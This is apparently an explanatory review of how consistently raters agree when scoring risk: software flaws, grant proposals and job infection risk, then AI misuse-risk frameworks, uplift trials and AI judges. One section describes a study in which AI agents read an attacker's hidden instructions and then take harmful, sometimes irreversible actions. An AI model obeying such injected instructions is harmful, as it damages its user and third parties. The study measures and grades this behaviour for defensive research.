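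| Metric | Flaw | Most common choice | Finn's coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack Vector | Google Chrome | Network, about 70% | 0.33 |
| Attack Vector | Adobe Acrobat | Local, about 60% | 0.21 |
| Attack Vector | Banking app | Network, about 60% | 0.75 |
| User Interaction | Web page, malicious link | Required, 76% | 0.25 |
| User Interaction | Web page, stored malicious code | Required, 58% | 0.02 |
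| Scope | Five flaws | Unchanged, about 60% | 0.04–0.08 |

The banking app has a much higher Finn's coefficient than Acrobat, even though about the same share of raters chose the most common value for each. Most of the other raters of the app chose the neighbouring value on the scale, which lowers the coefficient less than a more distant choice would.

With users split 60–40 on Scope, two chosen at random would agree 52 percent of the time. One participant wrote that asking ten people about Scope gets you "10 coin tosses". FIRST, the organisation that maintains CVSS, removed Scope from version 4.0 in 2023.

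These choices can change a flaw's final label. A scorer who follows the official guidance gives the Chrome flaw 8.8, which is "high". Changing only the Attack Vector to Local, as about 30 percent of participants did, lowers the score to 7.8. Changing only the Scope, as about 40 percent did, raises it to 9.6, which is "critical".

Users were also inconsistent with their own earlier scores. Nine months later, 59 participants scored two of the same flaws again, and 68 percent gave at least one a different severity label. Of the 118 repeated ratings, 51 had changed. These users had received no new evidence and had not seen a colleague's score, so some of the disagreement between scorers probably comes from the same inconsistency.

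Organisations' published scores differ too. Wunder and colleagues describe an earlier survey of 384 people, in which 38 percent of ratings had a different severity label from the one in the US National Vulnerability Database. In 2023 the security company VulnCheck examined about 25,000 flaws scored by both that database and the software's maker, and found that the two scores conflicted in 56 percent of cases. A software maker may know its product better than the database's staff, but it also has a reason to prefer a low score.

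Neither years of using CVSS nor attending an official course predicted better scoring in the 196-person survey, but few participants had taken the course, so this is a weak test of training. People who consulted the official documents while scoring did better, as did those who correctly answered questions about difficult cases they cover. About 30 percent had never read the documents. Under the guidance, for example, visiting a web page with stored malicious code counts as user interaction, but 42 percent of participants did not mark user interaction as "Required" for that flaw.

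The study judged scores by whether they matched the official guidance, so its results don't show which flaws cause the most damage. FIRST says that CVSS measures severity and should not be used to measure risk, yet 56 percent of participants use it in risk assessments. One participant described deliberately choosing an unsuitable Attack Vector because the score otherwise seemed too high. A fixed formula cannot prevent this, because a scorer who knows it can choose inputs that produce the score they want.

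### Four panels, one set of grant applications

The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) uses panels of scientists to score research proposals from 1 (exceptional) to 9 (poor). Three reviewers read each proposal closely and give preliminary scores. The panel then discusses the stronger half, the three reviewers announce revised scores, and all members vote.

Pier, Raclaw and colleagues (2017), in *Your comments are meaner than your score*, recreated this process with 42 experienced reviewers in four panels. The panels drew on the same pool of 25 cancer research applications, so the study is close to the test that influenza scoring lacks. The table gives Krippendorff's alpha at each stage.

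| Scores | Average agreement within panels | Agreement between panels |
|---|---|---|
| Three reviewers, before discussion | 0.09 | 0.23 |
| Three reviewers, after discussion | 0.55 | 0.10 |
| Whole panel, final | 0.67 | −0.05 |

Discussion made scores within each panel much more alike but increased the differences between panels. For the 12 applications that at least two panels discussed, the gap between the highest and lowest panel averages grew, on average, from 0.7 to 1.3 points. In three panels, one application's average scores went from 2.0, 2.7 and 3.3 before discussion to 2.0, 2.9 and 5.0 after it. A fourth panel never discussed that application because its preliminary score there was too weak.

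The recordings suggest how this happened. NIH leaves terms such as "outstanding" and "excellent" largely undefined, so panel members worked out their meaning as they talked. In one meeting, all three reviewers gave an application a 4. The chair remarked that this was a very good score for a proposal with such serious problems, and all three changed their scores to 5. In another panel, reviewers who had started from the same average of 3.0 kept it there.

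The four panels had similar average scores overall, so the differences did not come from one panel always being stricter. Each panel seems to have developed its own standard case by case. In the WHO influenza panel's teleconferences, one member's remark could likewise shape the standard the panel applied.

Twelve applications are few, and all 25 were fairly strong, which lowers alpha. The same objection applies to *Low agreement among reviewers evaluating the same NIH grant applications* (Pier, Brauer and colleagues, 2018), which found no agreement among 43 individual reviewers. *Local versus global inter-rater reliability for evaluating the internal validity* (Erosheva, Martinková and Lee) showed how much a narrow range of quality can lower agreement. Across 72 applications to another biomedical programme, a single reviewer's reliability was about 0.4, but it fell to near zero in some subsets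 of the best applications. A narrow range could therefore explain much of the low agreement before discussion, but it does not readily explain why discussion pushed agreement in opposite directions within and between panels.

The 2018 study also found that reviewers disagreed on how to turn a given number of strengths and weaknesses into a score, so two reviewers could list the same faults and still give different scores.

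### Weak points and halo effects

In Schmaling and Gallo (2024), *An experimental study of simulated grant peer review*, 605 experienced reviewers each scored two short summaries of imaginary proposals. One summary described an outstanding proposal with no weaknesses. The other described a proposal with a risky scientific approach, a risky lead investigator or both, assigned at random.

Reviewers agreed most about the flawless proposal, and 55 percent gave it the same overall score. For the proposal with both weaknesses, only 29 percent chose the most common score. Eighty-three reviewers scored their summaries again two weeks later. The average reliability of their repeated scores was 0.52 for the flawless proposal and between 0.31 and 0.47 for the others. The lower figures come from groups of 26 to 30 people, so they are rough estimates.

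Weaknesses also affected scores for unrelated items. All the weaker versions described the research environment identically, but its average score was 1.95 when only the approach was risky and 3.01 when both the approach and the investigator were. Psychologists call this a halo effect. Raters can cause scores for separate items to move together even when the rubric defines the items independently. The correlated influenza scores might partly reflect the same effect.

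### Expertise, training and more reviewers

The largest recent study suggests that choosing better-qualified reviewers would not solve the problem of disagreement. *Why do reviewers disagree?* (Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues, 2026) analysed 89,284 reviews from four Norwegian funders, which score applications from 1 to 7. Reviewers' scores differed from the application's mean score by 0.57 points on average. Reliability was 0.18 to 0.29 for a single review and 0.50 to 0.65 for an application's average score.

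Reviewers chosen for their specialist knowledge disagreed about 15 percent more than others, perhaps because they noticed technical problems on which informed people differ, or because they received harder applications. *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise* also found slightly larger score differences between pairs of more expert reviewers. In the Norwegian data, reviewers assigned to examine applications in depth disagreed about 6 percent less than ordinary panel members.

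Hesselberg and colleagues calculate that removing every reviewer's general tendency to score high or low would reduce disagreement by only about 1.5 percent. Most of the disagreement was specific to particular pairings of reviewer and application, so a correction based on a reviewer's usual scores cannot remove it.

There is also little evidence that training helps. Hesselberg and colleagues cite a Cochrane review that found only ten controlled trials of training for grant and journal reviewers, and no clear evidence that any method worked. One randomised trial, *Individual versus general structured feedback to improve agreement in grant peer review* (Hesselberg, Fostervold and colleagues, 2021), compared personal feedback with general feedback. The two groups differed in how often reviewers agreed on whether a proposal was eligible, but not in how far apart their scores were. Agreement on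 scores did not change from the year before.

Averaging independent reviews is the most predictable way to get a repeatable score, but it takes many of them. The Norwegian funders had about three to five reviews per application and would need 8 to 14 to reach a reliability of 0.75.

Pina, Hren and Marušić (2015), in *Peer Review Evaluation Process of Marie Curie Actions*, found high agreement among reviewers of proposals for European Union fellowships and research networks, both in their independent scores and between those scores and the final consensus. They suggest that the high quality of the proposals may be part of the reason.

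*NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity* (Fang, Bowen and Casadevall, 2016) found that reviewers' scores were poor predictors of how productive funded grants would be. Agreement between reviewers would matter less if the scores predicted good research. This kind of study can follow only funded projects, so it cannot show how well reviewers screen out bad proposals, but it does suggest that small differences between good scores mean little.

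### Rating jobs for infection risk

During the COVID-19 pandemic, nine experts, three each from Denmark, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom, rated the infection risk of 436 occupations. *Exposure to a SARS-CoV-2 infection at work* (Oude Hengel, Burdorf and colleagues, 2021) reports how well they agreed at every step. The experts first scored each job alone from 0 to 3 on six items. They then discussed unclear definitions and difficult jobs, and revised their scores independently. Next, the experts in each country settled on one score per job and item, and finally representatives of the three countries compared the results. The table gives the weighted kappas.

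| Item | Alone | After the meeting | Country scores | After countries compared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of people nearby | 0.51 | 0.54 | 0.60 | 0.65 |
| Nature of contacts | 0.64 | 0.63 | 0.70 | 0.76 |
| Contaminated workspaces | 0.65 | 0.63 | 0.75 | 0.80 |
| Indoors or outdoors | 0.56 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.65 |
| Social distancing | 0.67 | 0.66 | 0.74 | 0.79 |
| Face covering | 0.17 | 0.34 | 0.56 | 0.60 |

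The meeting substantially improved agreement only on face covering. The experts had found that item's definition unclear and rewrote it, along with the definition for the number of people nearby. Differences between jobs accounted for 19 percent of the variance in face-covering scores before the meeting and 34 percent afterwards. Agreement on the four items with unchanged definitions fell slightly. This suggests that the new wording helped more than the discussion did, although the study did not test the two separately.

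The later increases are harder to interpret because the last two columns show agreement among three country scores instead of nine individual scores, and combining scores usually raises reliability by itself. If each country had averaged the scores of three interchangeable experts, the Spearman–Brown formula would predict a reliability of roughly 0.78 for the number of people nearby, compared with the 0.60 the study found. This comparison is approximate, and there were also real differences between countries. For example, the Danish experts treated debt collectors as home workers, while the Dutch and British experts did not.

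A numerical definition did not guarantee agreement either. The experts later added an item for the share of migrants in each job, with bands such as 1 to 10 percent, but its kappa was only 0.14. The British team used national statistics while the other two teams relied on their own estimates, and the true shares probably differed between countries. Criteria that refer to something observable can improve agreement only if raters have similar observations.

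Oude Hengel and colleagues also report an early check against British infection survey data. The proportion of infected workers rose slightly with the risk score on each item. The dataset was small, but it allowed the scores to be tested against something other than expert opinion, which is rarely possible with the influenza tools.

### Testing the experts

Structured expert judgement builds such a check into the procedure. In the mathematician Roger Cooke's method, experts estimate quantities instead of choosing points on a scale. For each quantity, they give a middle estimate and a range they think has a 90 percent chance of containing the true value. The organisers know the answers to some of the questions, but the experts do not.

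If an expert answers 20 such questions, about 18 of the ranges should contain the true value. An expert whose ranges contain it only 10 times is overconfident. The method also rewards narrow ranges, since anyone could capture the true value by giving enormous ones. Each expert's weight is the product of their scores for accuracy and narrowness, and experts with very poor accuracy can receive a weight of zero. The organisers use these weights to combine the experts' answers to the questions that matter.

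Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross Validation for the Classical Model of Structured Expert Judgment*, used 33 studies to test whether weighting experts by their performance on known-answer questions beats a simple average. They set the weights with some of the questions and tested them on the rest. The weighted combination did better in 26 of the 33 studies on an index that multiplies accuracy by the narrowness of the ranges. Its advantage came from narrower ranges, while the simple average's ranges contained the true value at closer to the stated rate. Someone who mainly fears being surprised by an extreme outcome might therefore prefer the simple average.

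Cooke's method also depends on test questions that resemble the real ones. Influenza experts could estimate the results of an unpublished animal experiment, but doing so accurately would not prove that they can judge the chance of a pandemic. Nor could the method weight experts by the accuracy of their IRAT point scores, because nobody will ever learn a virus's true score for population immunity.

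The IDEA protocol ("investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate") keeps discussion but limits its influence. Experts research a question and answer it privately, then see the group's anonymous answers and discuss why they differ. They don't have to reach a consensus. Each expert then makes a second private estimate, and the organisers average the results.

Hemming, Walshe and colleagues (2018), in *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol*, randomly divided 76 people into eight groups and asked them to predict 14 future measurements and events on the Great Barrier Reef. When compared with the actual outcomes, the group averages almost always did better than individual members, and second estimates were generally better than first ones. The study is good evidence for averaging and for a private second round, but it did not compare IDEA with other discussion methods.

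Discussion may have helped these groups because they were estimating things that someone would later measure, so a member could point to a relevant fact or clear up an ambiguous question. The NIH panels also had to decide what a score of 4 meant, and no later measurement could have shown which panel was right.

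## Published scoring systems for AI misuse risk

AI developers and research organisations publish several kinds of rating for misuse risk. Developers mostly sort their own models into levels described in words. The ratings that most resemble the IRAT cover specialised biology software instead of general-purpose models. Amazon has replaced the overall rating with an experiment with human participants. Little of this work reports statistics on rater agreement.

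### Developers' capability thresholds

A capability threshold is a level of ability, described in advance, at which a developer has said it will apply stronger safeguards or stop. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, revised in April 2025, has thresholds for three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. For each area, OpenAI writes a threat model, a description of how severe harm could occur, and then sets measurable thresholds.

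OpenAI chooses these areas by five criteria. The risk should be plausible, measurable, severe, "net new", and either instantaneous or impossible to remedy. The measurability requirement excludes dangers that nobody can yet test for. IRAT experts, by contrast, score an element even when the data are poor and record their low confidence separately.

OpenAI's scale has two levels, High and Critical. Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025) reported that the company had stopped distinguishing between "low" and "medium" risk. Two models below High therefore look the same on this scale, even if one is far more capable.

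The levels also depend heavily on the assessor's judgment. Under OpenAI's definition, a model is Critical in cybersecurity if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened real-world critical systems without human help. It also qualifies if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a broad goal. An assessor has to decide how many systems count as "many" and what makes a target "hardened", much as the NIH reviewers had to decide what "excellent" meant.

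Anthropic and Google DeepMind use other scales. *BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026) summarises where the three companies placed some of their recent models.

| Developer and model | Developer's own classification |
|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.8 | Needs safeguards equivalent to AI Safety Level 3; below the "CB-2" threshold |
| OpenAI, GPT-5.5 | High in biology and chemistry; High in cybersecurity |
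| Google DeepMind, Gemini 3 Pro | Below the CBRN Critical Capability Level, but at the alert threshold |
| Google DeepMind, Gemini 3.1 Pro | Below the CBRN Critical Capability Level |

The companies define these three middle levels differently. Anthropic applied its safeguards because Opus 4.8 could plausibly help people with basic technical backgrounds to pursue weapons that already exist. Anthropic's CB-2 threshold concerns help for experts and novel weapons. A Google DeepMind model can reach an alert threshold while remaining below the level the alert is for. OpenAI's two-level scale has no equivalent threshold.

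*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) compares the wording of several developers' frameworks, including some older versions. OpenAI refers to "novice actors", while Amazon refers to a "non-subject matter expert", meaning someone with a little relevant training. Amazon is also the only developer in the comparison whose CBRN threshold requires a model to help people "reliably" produce and deploy a weapon. If a model gave decisive help to one novice in fifty and none to the rest, Amazon might place it below its threshold, while a developer with no reliability requirement might place it above its own.

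Levels can also hide gradual change. Marshall and colleagues report that Anthropic judged Opus 4.7 effectively unchanged from Opus 4.6, and expected Opus 4.8 without safeguards to match or exceed Opus 4.7. If a company compares each model only with the one before, several small increases could add up before anyone notices that the assigned level no longer fits.

Chinese researchers also describe risk in words. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) applies a method from Shanghai AI Lab and Concordia AI, an AI safety organisation. Assessors consider what a model can do, who might misuse it and under what conditions. Experts then suggest which groups an ability would help, from novices to teams of hundreds of researchers, and whether the uplift would be "considerable" or "significant". The assessors left out several abilities that might matter a lot, because no standard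 benchmarks existed for them.

A developer usually publishes one classification for each model in each risk area. Several employees may have debated it, but outsiders cannot calculate a measure of rater agreement, such as kappa or alpha, from a single consensus answer.

### Outside tests and OpenAI's "Critical" rating

An outside body can still compare its own findings with a developer's classification. OpenAI rated GPT-5.6 Sol as High in cybersecurity. Before releasing its next model, GPT-6 Astra, the company wrote that preliminary results were strong enough that "we cannot rule out Critical capability level". Mathrubhumi (2026), an Indian news outlet, reported that Astra, unveiled on 3 September, was the first model to reach the Critical level.

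The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government organisation founded in 2023, is one of the bodies that test frontier models independently of their developers. It has studied more than 30 frontier systems, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. One of its methods is the cyber range, a simulated computer network built by experts, in which a model has to complete a whole attack by itself.

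Success on a range would only partly meet OpenAI's definition of Critical. It would suggest that a model can carry out a whole attack without human help, but one simulated network cannot show what the model would do to many real critical systems. AISI acknowledges that its ranges lack some features of well-defended real networks, such as active defenders and penalties for setting off alerts.

Even if a second assessor used OpenAI's own levels and gave one or two models the same ratings as the developer, that would be very little evidence about agreement in general. If both assessors rated the same two models Critical and rated no others, kappa could not be calculated, because the agreement expected by chance would be 100 percent and the formula would divide by zero. A proper test would need models from both sides of the threshold and a second assessor who had not seen the developer's ratings.

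Irregular, another outside evaluator, tested GPT-6 Astra and published its findings on its own scale. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* gives the share of challenges each model solved on FrontierCyber, a test that uses real software and hardware.

| Difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

Astra clearly did better than Sol, but these results do not establish a rating of High or Critical. Readers could cite the 39 percent on Hard challenges to support OpenAI's rating or the zero on Elite ones to dispute it. The difficulty labels are also imperfect, since both models solved a larger share of the Hard challenges than of the Medium ones.

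### Scores for specialised biology software

The scoring systems most similar to the IRAT cover AI-enabled biological tools, which are specialised programs that help researchers with tasks such as designing proteins. These tools differ from general-purpose models in what they do and in how an assessor can study them.

In *Why we recommend risk assessments over evaluations for AI-enabled biological tools (BTs)*, Smith, Rose and colleagues at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, explain why these tools are difficult to test directly. Each type of tool needs its own tests, and many tools need a skilled user. Governments can find the leading general-purpose models by looking at a few companies and the computing power they use, but many universities and firms build advanced biology tools, some with fairly little computing power. Designing a test can also be dangerous if it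 requires working out how to complete a harmful task. Smith and colleagues therefore recommend that experts judge most tools from published research and interviews, and test them directly only when that evidence is insufficient. CDC panels similarly score viruses from studies that other people have done.

The centre and RAND Europe, part of the policy research organisation RAND, used this approach for their Global Risk Index for AI-enabled Biological Tools. Zakaria (2026), in *Global Risk Index AI-Enabled Biological Tools*, outlines six steps:

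1. Define eight categories of tool.
2. Search for tools in those categories, which produced 1,131.
3. Cut the list to 57 finalists.
4. Record when and where developers released each one, and which steps towards misuse it might affect.
5. Assess each finalist on two dimensions: its misuse-relevant capabilities, and its maturity and availability.
6. Combine the results into a composite score with three levels of recommended action.

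RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools* rated 13 of the 57 tools Red, which indicates high concern, and 15 Amber, which calls for case-by-case follow-up. The remaining 29 needed no immediate action. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites what appear to be the same results, stating that 23 percent of the highest-performing tools had high misuse potential and that 61.5 percent of those were fully open source, which would be 8 of the 13 Red tools. These percentages describe advanced tools that the researchers selected, so they do not apply to biology software in general.

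Like the IRAT, the index uses fixed dimensions, expert assessment and a combined result. But the CDC keeps emergence and impact separate, whereas the index merges capability and availability into one composite. Depending on how it merges them, a powerful tool that few people can obtain might receive the same colour as a weaker one that anybody can download, though officials would probably want to treat the two differently. If the composite comes from a grid of the two dimensions, Louis Anthony Cox's objections to risk matrices also apply.

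Neither Zakaria nor RAND's project page gives the formula for the composite or a measure of agreement between assessors. Outsiders would also struggle to measure agreement. In *AI-enabled Biological Tool Policy Dashboard*, Manlangit, Sorensen and colleagues (2026) note that the index does not name the tools it covers, probably because a list of the most dangerous ones could help someone misuse them. They had to assemble a substitute set of protein engineering models. A second panel could score that set, but could not compare its results with the original ones tool by tool. The IRAT is much easier to check because the CDC can publish a virus's name and its ten average scores.

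RAND is developing a successor, the Risk Index Observatory, which it intends to update continuously. Software will search the web for new tools, and a specialised language model will analyse their technical descriptions to help prioritise them for expert review. The public will see summaries, while governments that RAND trusts will see more detailed assessments. Automatic screening could apply one standard to thousands of tools, which no panel could do. It could also miss the same kind of tool every time, and experts would then rarely review the cases that might reveal the mistake.

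The observatory will also include a calculator for developers. They will enter a tool's characteristics and their release plans, and the calculator will estimate the tool's risk and suggest voluntary safeguards. RAND stresses that this will not serve as a safety certificate. That caution seems wise, since developers could choose inputs that produce a low score, as at least one CVSS user has done.

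In February 2026, RAND also published *Developing a Risk-Scoring Tool for Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Biological Design*, by Williams, Del Castello and colleagues. Marshall and colleagues describe the tool as having two components. One assesses the capacity of the person or group who might attempt the misuse, and the other scores risk factors for the biological change they might attempt with AI. The tool therefore scores a combination of an actor and a biological change, whereas the Global Risk Index scores software. The same AI program could be part of both a low-risk combination and a high-risk one.

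Including the actor brings the score closer to misuse risk than a list of the software's abilities would, but it also makes the choice of formula important. If the two components were added, a very dangerous modification could produce a fairly high total even for someone who had no chance of carrying it out, a weakness the IRAT shares.

Del Castello and Willis (2025), in *Assessing the Impacts of Technology Maturity and Diffusion*, had earlier demonstrated a repeatable way to use expert judgement to assess how new technology affects the ability to misuse biology. They suggest consulting a wider range of experts in future, which would also show whether the results depend on who takes part.

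*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) takes a simpler approach and sorts the abilities of biological AI into risk tiers. The tiers combine how useful an ability would be for misuse, how accessible it is, and how serious the consequences could be. The paper calls them a "coordinating heuristic" for governance and explicitly states that they are not a validated scoring system. It also argues that an ability has no fixed tier, because its risk depends on the context.

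Context matters more as people combine these tools with general-purpose models. Zakaria warns that connecting a biology tool to a general-purpose model for planning could make misuse easier, and *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), from the industry body Frontier Model Forum, focuses on such combinations. A system that scores the two kinds of software separately could miss a risk that arises mainly when someone uses them together.

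### Amazon's comparison of people with and without a model

Gupta and colleagues, of Amazon and the firm Nemesys Insights, wanted to measure uplift directly. Earlier studies had done so in ways that are hard to compare. Among those they review, a RAND study of 15 teams found no significant difference between teams with and without a model, while an Anthropic trial with eight to ten people in each condition reported that one model multiplied performance by 2.53. A significance test and a ratio are not on the same scale, and the studies also used different people, tasks and models.

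Gupta and colleagues set out Threshold Exceedance Criteria, rules that fix in advance who takes part, which tasks they attempt and how large an effect counts as uplift. They then applied the rules to an unnamed frontier model before its release. Participants wrote plans for imaginary attacks, and nobody carried out any part of them.

The researchers invited more than 7,000 people and ended with 527 participants, although the published group sizes add up to 531. For three of the four kinds of weapon, participants needed at least one college-level course in a relevant science but could not have a degree in it. The nuclear part had no minimum. The researchers excluded complete beginners from the other parts because they would struggle to act on technical advice, and experts because they might succeed without the model.

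Participants worked in three groups:

- The crossover group planned for six hours with a search engine, then returned for a four-hour session and revised their plans with the model.
- The control group planned once, with only the search engine.
- The treatment group planned once, with the model from the start.

The design measures uplift in two ways. Generative uplift is the difference between plans that people wrote from scratch with the model and plans that others wrote without it. Revisionist uplift is the improvement in the crossover group's plans from the first session to the second.

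A pool of 67 experts graded the plans without knowing which participants had used the model. Staff had removed remarks that would have revealed this. Technical experts rated each stage of a plan for accuracy and completeness on 11-point scales and estimated that stage's chance of success. Operational experts, who specialise in fields such as terrorism and policing, estimated whether the planner could carry out the non-scientific parts and whether the security forces would intervene. Both groups also estimated the whole plan's chance of success.

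At least two technical and two operational experts graded every plan. An extra expert joined when two scores differed by at least 3 points on an 11-point scale or 30 percentage points on a probability. The researchers then averaged the scores for each plan and compared the groups' averages.

The main criterion, "material uplift", requires the model to improve at least one measure by an amount that is statistically significant, after correction for the number of comparisons, and at least 10 percent of the measure's range. For example, an average estimated probability would have to rise by at least 10 percentage points. Both conditions must hold for generative and revisionist uplift alike.

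The study has three further criteria. Experts must rate at least 10 percent of the model's instruction as equal to that of an experienced teacher with a doctorate. The model must give technical instructions to the people who wrote more than 70 percent of the plans, which the researchers check by searching for keywords. The experts' average estimates of success must exceed thresholds based mostly on how often real plots have succeeded. The researchers count the model as providing uplift in a domain only if it meets every criterion there.

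| Domain | Material uplift | Expert-level instruction | Chance of delivery (threshold) | Chance of mass casualties (threshold) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical | No | 69% | 11% (55%) | 11% (3%) |
| Biological | No | 19% | 7% (26%) | 2.6% (4%) |
| Radiological | Yes | 68% | 23% (7%) | 21% (2%) |
| Nuclear | No | 26% | 8% (17%) | – |

Only the radiological domain met all the criteria. Amazon added safeguards to the model before its wider release, and Gupta and colleagues report that it no longer exceeded the thresholds when they tested it again.

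The instruction criteria did little to distinguish the four domains, because the model passed the expert-level test in all of them and 96 to 98 percent of plans involved technical instructions. The CDC dropped five influenza elements for a similar reason in its 2014 vaccine comparison.

### Agreement between Amazon's graders

Gupta and colleagues do not report a kappa, an ICC or an alpha. They also do not appear to say how often two graders disagreed enough to need an extra expert, which would have been a rough guide to agreement. Two graders could differ by 2 points on an 11-point scale without an extra expert joining, although an average improvement of about 1 point could count as material uplift.

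Grading errors matter less when comparing groups than they would for a single panel score. Each group had roughly 35 to 50 participants, so many individual errors should cancel out. If a grader consistently gives every plan 2 points too few, the gap between plans with and without the model stays the same, provided that the grader sees a similar mix of both. Random errors still make a real effect harder to detect.

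The criterion based on real plots does not have this advantage, because it compares the experts' estimates with a fixed number. Technical and operational experts both estimated the chance that each whole plan would succeed, and their published averages sometimes differed widely. For radiological plans, the technical and operational averages for delivery were 23 and 25 percent. For biological plans, they were 7 and 25 percent for delivery, and 2.6 and 19.6 percent for mass casualties. Different expertise may explain these gaps, since a biologist may notice a fatal scientific error that a policing specialist would miss.

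The researchers used the lower of the two averages. If they had used the higher one, the biological plans would have exceeded the threshold for mass casualties and missed the one for delivery by one percentage point. The domain would still have failed on material uplift, so the final result would not have changed. But an evaluator who recruited mostly operational specialists could have reported much higher estimates from the same plans.

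The 7 percent radiological threshold for delivery also rests on few cases, since only 3 of 42 known plots led to a release. The 55 percent chemical threshold comes from 387 plots. The chemical plans, at 11 percent, would have passed the radiological threshold, and the radiological plans, at 23 percent, would have failed the chemical one. Passing in one domain and failing in another therefore doesn't show which plans the experts considered more likely to succeed.

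Revisionist uplift has a different weakness. The control group did not return for a second session, so nobody revised a plan without the model. Some of the crossover group's improvement may have come from four more hours of work rather than the model.

It is also unclear how the radiological result satisfied the main criterion. That criterion requires both generative and revisionist uplift, but Gupta and colleagues mention only significant generative uplift when they describe the radiological domain. A second team applying the criteria might not know whether such a result meets the main one.

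Amazon's rule requires much stronger evidence than OpenAI used when it said it could not rule out a Critical rating. A study can miss real uplift because it has too few participants, because its correction for multiple comparisons is strict, or because uplift appears in new plans but not revised ones. In each case, the model would stay below the threshold under Amazon's rule. A developer that raises its rating whenever it cannot rule out a danger might classify the same model one level higher on the same data.

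### Numbers for general-purpose models

No published system appears to score general-purpose AI models the way the IRAT scores viruses, by having several experts rate fixed items and combining their ratings with a public formula. A little-known one may exist. Some related projects produce numerical scores; for example, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* combines weighted percentages, but it rates companies' documents, not their models.

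Marshall and colleagues, most of whom work at the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, score models with a benchmark of 542 biology prompts written by fifteen specialists. A model should refuse 398 of them when an ordinary user asks, and answer the other 144. Reviewers had to approve every prompt unanimously, so the final set does not show how often they disagreed at first about what was dangerous.

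A model's main score is the share of the 398 prompts that it refuses. The highest score among 52 models was about 96 percent, more than 90 percentage points above the lowest. Because one team gave every model the same prompts, these scores are much easier to compare than the developers' own categories. However, they measure only whether a model answers, so useless advice counts the same as accurate instructions. Marshall and colleagues also did not test whether users could trick a model into answering.

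The scores can also go out of date even if the developer doesn't announce a new model. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro refused 45.5 percent of the prompts in one test and 73.5 percent in a later one, after changes to its safeguards. Two evaluators could therefore get very different results from a model with the same name without either making a mistake. Influenza experts have less trouble with this because they score a named strain from a particular patient or animal.

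*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025), a report from the research organisation GovAI, addresses how to convert tests of what a model can do into assessments of risk. If such an assessment gave a probability, it would have units, unlike an IRAT total, and two people who reached different answers could compare their assumptions to see where they differed. But they would still have to supply numbers for events that have rarely or never happened, so a precise result might rest on little more than the judgement a panel would have expressed as a score from 1 to 10.

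## How far raters agree when they judge AI systems

No published study appears to measure how closely experts agree when they score a frontier model's catastrophic-misuse risk. Researchers have measured agreement on other judgements about AI systems, such as what a software agent did and whether a chatbot's reply could harm a suicidal person. Agreement tends to be higher when raters can point to a particular action or phrase. In most of these studies, however, the raters are AI models, which researchers use because they are cheap and fast.

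### Grading what an agent did

AI agents can take actions such as sending emails or deleting files. In *Beyond Attack-Success Rate*, Owiredu-Ashley (2026) studied agents that read material containing an attacker's hidden instructions, and graded the worst thing each agent then did on a scale from L0 (no harm) to L6. L3 is an action that the user cannot undo but that affects nobody else, L4 is one that reaches another person, and L5 is one that gives somebody new access. L6 is a chain of increasingly severe harmful actions.

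A computer program graded every episode by fixed rules. Three AI judges, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, then graded 188 episodes from a plain description of the agent's actions, without seeing the program's answers. Krippendorff's alpha among the judges was 0.91, and each judge chose the same level as the program in 86 to 97 percent of episodes.

Yet all three judges gave an L4 to every episode the program had rated L6. Their scores reflected the worst single action but not the escalation. This error did not lower alpha, because all three judges made it.

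The choice of episodes also favoured a high alpha. The program graded 94 of the 188 episodes L0 and 79 L4, so the judges mostly had to separate harmless episodes from those in which the agent had reached an outsider. It graded only three episodes L6, so the study has the least evidence about the most severe cases, which would matter most for assessing catastrophic misuse.

Owiredu-Ashley notes that AI judges agreed far less in earlier work, when they graded how fully a chatbot complied with a harmful request. A completed action may be easier to grade than the helpfulness of a text.

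### Clear wording and clinical judgement

In *Medical Fine-Tuning Reshapes, Not Reduces, Patient-Facing AI Risk*, Doshi (2026) used three AI judges to look for six kinds of risky language in 1,200 answers to patients' questions. The judges rated the severity of each kind from 0 to 5, on a scale with written examples for several levels.

| Kind of language | Alpha for severity |
|---|---|
| Doses | 0.71 |
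| How urgently to seek care | 0.66 |
| Drugs that patients should not combine | 0.62 |
| Instructions to start, stop or change a treatment | 0.53 |
| Overconfident claims | 0.31 |
| High-alert medicines | 0.19 |
| Overall risk | 0.48 |

Doshi attributes the pattern to the wording of the categories. A dose contains a number and a unit that every judge can find, while the two categories with the lowest agreement require clinical judgement. But the rubric was quite specific about those two as well, with a list of high-alert medicines and a list of hedging words, such as "might", that would stop a claim from counting as overconfident. The judges still had to decide whether an answer was advising someone about a medicine or only mentioning it, and they disagreed about that as much as they did about severity. A detailed definition may not help much if judges still have to decide something it leaves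 open.

The overall score is the highest severity in any category, so one unreliable category can determine it. A weighted average like the IRAT's would reduce that problem, but it could hide a severe result among several mild ones. Doshi has not yet reported how the AI judges' scores compare with those of clinicians.

Caban found a similar divide in a survey of 55 papers on evaluating AI agents, which Caban and three AI models each classified separately. They agreed well on which agreement statistic each paper reported, if any (alpha of 0.83), but less well on three questions that needed more interpretation, such as whether the statistic suited the study's design (alpha between 0.37 and 0.54). Their estimates of the share of papers that misused or left out such statistics ranged from 61 to 84 percent.

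The finding that 26 of the 55 papers gave no chance-corrected statistic is therefore better supported than Caban's broader criticism of the field. But Caban chose the papers to illustrate different kinds of failure, so the proportion may be lower across the field.

### Severity with and without a rubric

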